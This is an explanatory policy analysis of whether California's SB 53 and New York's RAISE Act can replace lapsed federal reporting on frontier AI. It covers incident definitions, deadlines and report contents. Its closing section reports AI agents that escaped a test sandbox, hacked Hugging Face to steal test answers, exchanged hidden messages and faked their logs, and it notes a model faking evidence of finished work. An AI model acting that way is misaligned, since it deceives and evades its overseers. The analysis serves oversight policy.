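# Can California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act replace federal reporting on frontier AI?

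## What did Washington require AI developers to report, and what is left?

Frontier AI reporting rules require the companies that train the largest AI models to tell a public authority what they are building, what risks they have found and what has gone wrong. The US federal government began collecting such information in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a general reporting law. California and New York have since enacted laws that require developers to report serious incidents to state offices and publish safety documents. Whether those laws can replace the federal duty depends first on what that duty was, and in practice it produced much less than its text required.

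The state laws use the same key terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one addition or multiplication). A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one whose yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in ways the laws list, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Federal visibility here means what US federal officials know about these models' capabilities, risks and incidents, and how soon they know it.

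### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (section 4.2(a); Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards.

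The companies had to keep the government informed of:

- their current and planned training of such models, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it, and what the company had done in response.

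The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any red-team results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster separately had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

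A definition based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set thresholds in computing power that would apply until the Secretary replaced them. The reporting duty covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. It covered a computing cluster if the machines were in one data centre, had connections of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that speed would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. Reports on clusters as well as models could have shown officials who was able to train a frontier model, not only who had announced a plan to do so. California and New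 York later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold for models but did not require reports on clusters.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect books and premises, and to take sworn testimony. These powers cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, so the Commerce Department had to fit its questions to that purpose.

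The task fell to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that military suppliers would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was making them. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in such products, so the government also needed to know how companies trained and tested their models. The questions on cybersecurity were there because hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model. Finally, adversaries could use a model to develop weapons, so the government needed to know which dangerous capabilities developers had found. Only this last argument is close to the state laws' concern with catastrophic risk. These arguments were an indirect basis for collecting safety information, but the questions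 they justified were probing.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The proposed rule would have required quarterly reporting under the order. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

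The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, and BIS added a catch-all category for other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security. This category would have covered a sudden rise in a model's abilities if the red-team results did not already show it. BIS also raised the connection speed in the cluster threshold to 300 gigabits per second and left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

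The rule's weak point was its speed. Suppose a developer notified BIS on 15 April, answered its questions by 15 May, and found on 16 May that a model in training could break into well-defended networks. Its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if BIS sent questions the same day, the company could take until 14 August to answer, 90 days after the discovery. BIS could have used the Act to ask sooner, but only if it had a reason to. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, raised a similar objection in its comment on the rule. It thought a quarterly snapshot would be of limited use without more context, and it wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within one week of discovery.

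BIS never made the rule final. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and a month later AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation withdrew the instruction to use the Defense Production Act to require this reporting, which was the basis for the proposed rule, but it did not amend the Act.

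### What companies reported in 2024

Because the rule never took effect, companies never had to file quarterly notices. But BIS wrote in its September 2024 notice that on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, called it a pilot survey.

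BIS referred to companies that had completed the survey and proposed to exempt them from reporting the same activities again, so some certainly answered. It did not say how many there were or what they answered. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies sent full test results or a few lines.

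The survey probably produced a single round of answers from a small group of companies, mostly about models still in planning or in training. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it noted that the computing threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". At that time, few if any finished models could have had red-team results that companies were required to report.

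Washington's system of regular reports still existed only in draft in January 2025, so no working system was lost then. The confidential answers may still have been richer than the public record suggests, and the number of models above the threshold would have grown. A fair comparison with the states has to separate the broad duty that the order and the proposed rule described from what officials carried out, which amounted to a survey.

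### What federal officials can still learn

The closest thing to a standing federal source today is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified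 settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

This improves on the 2023 order in one respect, because CAISI's staff can question the model directly, whereas the order would have given officials only the companies' accounts of their own tests. But a developer can decline to sign, and NIST's announcement mentions no duty to report an incident or an unexpected test result between evaluations. Meta is not among the companies it names.

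CAISI is also a weak institution. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its findings. This mainly affects the public and the states, since federal officials can presumably still read the results. Staff departures, however, directly affect how much the center can test.

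President Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order expressly rules out licensing and preclearance. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline.

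The framework covers a narrower subject than the 2023 order did. A model qualifies based on its cyber capabilities, which agencies measure with a classified benchmark, so a large gain in biological knowledge alone would not bring it within the framework. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are strict, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

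Events in the same month showed how officials learn of a danger when nobody has a duty to report it. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

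The alarm had come from outside both Anthropic and the government. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most*, reported for CNN that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found what it took to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had the power to act and used it with no more than a day's notice to the company, but they lacked regular information from which they could have judged whether this weakness was unusual.

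The settlement did create a sort of reporting commitment, but only for Anthropic. In a letter that Reuters saw and Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models and to inform it of any malicious activity. The promise to report malicious activity would not require Anthropic to report that a model was far more capable than expected, though the company might well raise this in talks about the release.

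Such talks can give the government a lot of information. In June the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. Officials must have known something about those capabilities before the public release, though no reporting law required OpenAI to disclose them. This is the best evidence against the view that the government has had no knowledge of frontier models since January 2025. It also shows how irregular the arrangement is, and OpenAI objected to making it the long-term default.

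For incidents, as opposed to new capabilities, the government has so far relied on requests. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The agencies ask organisations to share details of "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISI and an NSA center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. This definition suits the problem well, and it covers systems that the public has never used. However, organisations don't have to report anything except cyber incidents that other laws may already require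 them to report.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials have since agreed target dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. These steps may help the companies learn more about their own models, but the published milestones do not include a report to the government. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

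The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, which none of the voluntary arrangements allows. But it looks for unfair or deceptive conduct. It may learn a great deal about whether a company described its safety practices honestly, but probably long after the event.

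Congress had changed none of this by the start of December 2026, though several bills would. The American AI Security Act would make NSA review of covered models mandatory before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists disclosure of AI safety incidents among the subjects the party plans to pursue. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

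### The state laws

Only state statutes now impose a general duty to report on frontier AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to report critical safety incidents, which the laws define as a short list of serious events, and to publish documents on how they manage catastrophic risk.

| Law | Companies covered | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Frontier developers, with further duties for large frontier developers | Signed September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | In force |
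| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same lines of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Signed December 2025; final text March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |

Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier AI. Only California's law has been in operation for close to a year. The RAISE Act's duties have not begun, so in 2026 it can be judged only on its text. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) treats even California's law as still being implemented, with choices ahead that will matter well beyond the state.

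### Six tests for a substitute

To replace the federal duty, a state channel must give federal officials what that duty was meant to provide, but it doesn't have to copy it. Six tests for this follow from the history above.

1. It covers capability jumps before release. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what a model can do, which the developer may discover in its own tests. Nothing has gone wrong at that point, so a channel that opens only after an accident will miss it. The federal duty reached such jumps in principle, because it applied to planned training and to test results whether or not the company meant to release the model.

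2. It arrives in time. Officials need the information while they can still prepare defences or talk to the company. The proposed federal rule did badly here, and a state law with deadlines in days could do better.

3. It carries enough detail. A bare statement that a model has become more dangerous tells an official to worry but not what to do. The federal duty set a high standard, since it covered test results and countermeasures and BIS could follow up with questions.

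4. It reaches federal officials who can act. BIS would have received the reports directly, and it sits in the department that imposed the controls on Fable and Mythos. A report that stays in a state office adds nothing to federal visibility.

5. Someone can enforce it and check it. The Defense Production Act offered subpoenas, inspections and sworn testimony. CAISI can check a developer's claims by testing the model, but it cannot make the developer hand the model over.

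6. It is legally durable. The federal duty fails this test outright: the order lasted less than fifteen months and ended with a signature. A president cannot repeal a state statute, although Congress can displace one.

The tests do not carry equal weight. A quick but thin report can still be useful, because an official who knows that something has happened can ask for the rest. But a report that no federal official ever sees fails the fourth test, and however useful its detail is to California or New York, it leaves Washington no better informed.

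## Which events must a developer report to a state?

California requires a frontier developer to file an incident report only after one of four kinds of event, and New York will apply the same four from January 2027. Developers don't have to file one when a model becomes more capable. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or large-scale damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but it has enough conditions that a company could often argue it doesn't apply.

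### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The list comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the one in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury;
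- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the injury condition, the theft of a model's weights would not by itself oblige the developer to file an incident report in either state if nobody got hurt, even if the thief were a foreign intelligence service. This is the condition's oddest effect, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft that damages property, but that definition doesn't govern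 what companies report. The gap looks deliberate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing that September, lawmakers had narrowed some of the incident categories to events that result in harm, one of many changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

Neither law defines loss of control. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. It would be harder to show that the developer had lost control and that this caused the injury.

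For a catastrophe the bar is far higher: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Exactly 50 casualties would not be enough, and neither would two separate attacks that cost $600 million each. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
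- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through an attack that cost hospitals $2 billion, the case could therefore fall outside the definition. Both legislatures also excluded risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

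A risk of this size does not trigger a report until harm results from it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary first published by Lawfare, take this to mean harm as large as the definition describes. That is the natural reading, although the wording leaves some room to argue that a smaller harm from the same danger would also require a report.

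### What counts as deception

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, so it matters most for early warning. An event must meet all four of its conditions.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so lying to a customer, or to the owner of a computer it has broken into, does not count. Neither law defines deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that it is notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on an AI agent's intentions or on whether the agent tried to hide what it did. Erasing the record of its own commands would be a fairly clear case, but taking a forbidden shortcut in plain view would not be clear, because the model may simply have used every means it had to finish the task.

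The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which excludes much ordinary cheating. Arnold and Llerena mention a case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which a model asked to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. The model misrepresented its work but, as described, did not try to escape any restraint.

The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers run tests that try to get their models to deceive them, and if they had to report every resulting deception to the state, they would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question, so if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during an evaluation of hacking skill, the incident could still fall within the category.

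Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statutes don't provide a baseline for the increase, which could be the previous model, the same model a month earlier, or the risk that the developer had estimated. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. They note that most improvements in capability make an agent's actions potentially more consequential, but the chain of events from an incident with little damage to a future mass-casualty event is usually long.

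Because all four conditions must hold, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about whether a report is due. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each condition is 70 per cent likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The lawyer could advise in good faith that no report is due, even though each condition is more likely than not to hold.

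Officials often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or pointed to a wider danger, until they have information about it. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports exist to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require a report only once the information is known. In practice, the developer alone judges whether an event qualifies, and no state official sees the cases it decides not to report.

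### When the clock starts

Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York. Each state has an ordinary deadline and a shorter one for urgent danger.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the critical safety incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
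| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS office |
| Urgent notice | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | the same |
| Recipient | an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction | the same |

New York's ordinary deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the difference in when the deadline starts running may matter more. California's lawmakers did not specify when a company "discovers" an incident. It could be when an engineer sees the evidence or when the company concludes, after an investigation, that the incident meets the legal definition. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) largely rules out the second reading, because the deadline can start running when the company learns the facts.

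Suppose an engineer finds logs on 1 March 2027 that strongly suggest a reportable deception, and the company investigates and reaches a formal conclusion on 20 March. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief, New York's report is due on 4 March. California's is due on 16 March if the engineer's find counts as the discovery, or on 4 April if the formal conclusion does. A federal official who relied on California's report alone might wait a month longer than one who could see New York's.

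New York nearly adopted California's reporting rule. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed giving developers 15 days to report and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders negotiated the return of the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

A developer need not send the urgent notice to the state's AI office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES, for example if a developer finds that its model has helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer would still have to report to Cal OES within 15 days. The law firm Wiley reads New York's law the same way in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), saying that a company that has alerted the police must still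 report to the DFS office within 72 hours.

This notice could put a federal agency in direct contact with the developer, since the Federal Bureau of Investigation might well be an appropriate authority for a weapons case. But the developer could instead choose a state or local agency with jurisdiction. The notice covers only danger of death or serious physical injury, so an imminent attack on a payment system would not trigger the 24-hour deadline, however expensive the attack might be. Above all, the event must already count as a critical safety incident, so a model's mere ability to cause deaths tomorrow does not trigger either deadline.

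### What a report contains, and who can file one

The two states prescribe the same four items for an incident report:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could meet this requirement in four or five sentences. The Assembly committee's analysis at one point describes the third item as a detailed description, but the enacted text requires only a short one. The list does not expressly include the model's name, its test results, the safeguards active at the time, or the company's response. An official reading a minimal report would learn only that an incident had occurred and why the company considered it reportable.

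Arnold and Llerena list what investigators would need to know after a model escapes its test environment: how hard the escape was, whether the instructions pushed the model towards it, how the model differed from the public version, how long the company took to notice and stop it, whether the company had seen anything similar before, and whether any of the harm is continuing. An honest company might volunteer this information in its short statement, but neither law lists any of it as a separate item to report. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but neither law requires it to.

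New York may be able to remedy this by regulation. Its DFS office may consider requiring more information, including information from after an incident, so the four items could turn out to be a minimum there.

All frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, must report incidents. But in both states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report. California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10²⁶ threshold.

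Members of the public can file reports, as developers can. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal where both groups can submit them confidentially. New York's office must set up a similar mechanism. In both states, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

The public route is useful when an incident affects someone outside the company. The victim of an AI-driven intrusion may know about it before the developer does. This seems to have happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outsider is much less likely to know about an unreleased model that has done no visible damage.

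### A capability jump midway through training

Suppose a large frontier developer is halfway through training a model in a Texas data centre. In March its engineers test an intermediate version on 100 programs with known security flaws, and the model breaks into eight of them. When they repeat the test in May, it breaks into 70. The model has followed its instructions throughout, nobody outside the company has access to it, and nobody has suffered harm. Does the company have to file an incident report?

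If a thief copied a developer's model weights, the developer would not have to report it under the weight-theft category until someone died or was injured as a result, even though the theft itself would be dangerous.

The catastrophe category comes closer to applying. A model this good at breaking into software could plausibly carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack without human oversight, and the company's own staff may conclude that it now poses a catastrophic risk. But no harm has resulted, so that risk has not materialised. The developer has not lost control of the model either, and even a loss of control would have to be reported only if it caused a death or an injury.

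Deception is absent too, because the model did what the testers asked. The company might well have to file a report if its engineers found that the model had been able to break into all 70 programs in March and had deliberately concealed this. The model would then have deceived its developer in a way that arguably defeated the developer's monitoring, during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A hidden ability to attack software is also fairly good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the company would have to report only because the model hid the ability, so an equally capable model that showed everything it could do would remain unreported.

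Without a critical safety incident, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either. New York's law might not apply yet, since it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in that state. The unfinished model may not even count as a frontier model. The company became a frontier developer when it began the training run, but both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model halfway through training may not have used that many. The company may report the jump later in its regular filings, which follow their own schedule.

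Executive Order 14110 would have required the company to report the test result, because its reporting duty covered training in progress and tests of hacking skill. Officials might have waited up to 90 days for the result under the proposed rule, which never took effect. But the duty applied to what the company knew about its model, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Covington's *Biden administration releases artificial intelligence executive order* (2023) noted that the federal reporting duty might not affect most AI systems. The few companies it covered would have had to report on a wide range of subjects. California and New York also cover few companies, but they narrowed the subjects to four kinds of event.

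Today the developer in the example could still tell federal officials voluntarily. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified cyber benchmark that would measure this kind of jump. But the voluntary access period under the June 2026 order comes shortly before release, and this model is still months from release.

The result fits poorly with the reasons both legislatures gave for the duty. The California Legislature found that timely incident reports enable the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. New York's lawmakers adopted a shorter version that mentions monitoring but not responding. Yet neither legislature listed the emergence of such a capability as an incident. California's act calls for a liberal reading that serves its purposes, so a court might use the finding to settle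 a doubtful case of deception, but it could hardly use the finding to add a fifth kind of incident.

### Is the narrow trigger a mistake?

There are sensible reasons to require reports of only a few events. Models change constantly during training, and developers test many intermediate versions. If every notable gain required a report, state officials might receive many test scores and have no easy way to tell which mattered. A company can at least recognise an injury. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a related point about SB 53's whistleblower rules. They argued that the law needed a bright line because researchers who work on new things often disagree about what counts as a risk.

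The same groups considered SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also thought a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A vaguer reporting trigger would make errors more likely.

Reporting also creates a security risk, because a report that a model can break into a particular program is useful to criminals as well as officials. The trade groups warned that without very strong protection for the risk summaries that companies send to Cal OES, the law could make the public less safe. California's expert working group on frontier AI, which the governor convened after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, also advised care with details of specific vulnerabilities. It recommended telling those who could fix them before disclosing them more widely.

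These arguments better support requiring a short, confidential report than requiring no report. Both states' public records laws already exempt the reports, and a developer could report that its model had become much better at finding flaws without listing the flaws. On the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena argue that because the states ask for so little in each report, they can ask for reports more often and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Officials could also accept a brief notice first and get the details after the company had dealt with the problem.

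Their main objection is that if developers must report only after mass death or enormous damage, the government will learn little that it wouldn't hear anyway. This is convincing for the catastrophe category, but less so for a single injury after a loss of control. The victim's family and the local police might never learn that an AI system was involved, so a required report could give the government new information.

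A wider trigger was also politically possible. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's bill that required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours, including one that only showed an increased risk of critical harm. Even that version required an incident, so it might not have covered the test result in the example.

Some who shaped the law or must obey it have since changed their position. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now calls its failure to cover the Hugging Face breach a mistake. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the breach, has asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

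The need for a bright line is the hardest objection to answer, but developers' own capability thresholds could provide one. Both states require large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but developers do not have to file an incident report when a model crosses one in training. If reporting were required, companies would have a reason to set their thresholds high or to test less often. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in any duty that begins with a risk assessment, and they would counter it by setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

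## Did the 2026 Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

Based on the facts public in July 2026, OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach to California, but a month later this was much less clear. Agents built on OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Nobody was reported hurt, so deception was the only one of SB 53's four incident categories that could apply. Investigators then found that the agents had exchanged hidden messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings support most of what the deception category requires. The main remaining doubt is whether the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

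### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had told them to hack, but only within the test, and had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, but they found a way out and got online. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them.

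The main dates are:

- May: OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, as Pho reported in Mission Local.
- 9 to 13 July: The agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected and stopped without OpenAI's help. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent.
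- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.
- 10 August: Officials and company representatives testified at a hearing in the California Assembly.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its full account, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent review.

*August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises the independent review, which found that about 700 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together on the attack. Over seven days they exchanged hidden messages to share hacking tactics and conceal their cheating. The unreleased model accounted for 95 per cent of the activity.

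The review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew and when. This matters because California's reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident.

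### Cal OES's answer

When Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked him whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say whether the portal had received any reports. He had already acknowledged that the state knew of that summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure rather than through a reporting duty.

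Snow did not say which condition the breach had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan listed the law's thresholds as she understood them: computing power, company size, death or injury to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Snow did not correct her. The background paper for the hearing likewise described reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both summaries leave out deception, which requires no harm and is the one category that might have covered the breach. The hearing therefore produced an official conclusion about the breach without any public discussion of that category.

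OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was more cautious than Snow. He said that terms such as "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a definite legal classification while the company was still investigating.

In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, since a developer has nothing to report if its model breaks into a company without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone, and does little damage. But the statement doesn't settle whether a breach must be reported when the agents also falsified their own records.

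### The deception category applied to the breach

Arnold and Llerena examined whether the breach fit the deception category in July, before the outside reports appeared. They found some doubt about whether it met each condition. The August findings remove part of that doubt.

In July, there was little evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which might count as deception, but they might simply have been using every available means to complete the task. No public account showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs and hidden messages now provide evidence that they did. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system and not the company, but this distinction is weak because OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and a false result would have misled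 it.

The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The escape defeated a control, but an agent that exploits a technical weakness has not necessarily deceived anybody. The faked logs are better evidence, because a developer uses activity logs to see what its agents are doing. The hidden messages matter too, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. This condition is probably met, although a court would want to know which logs the agents altered and whether OpenAI relied on them.

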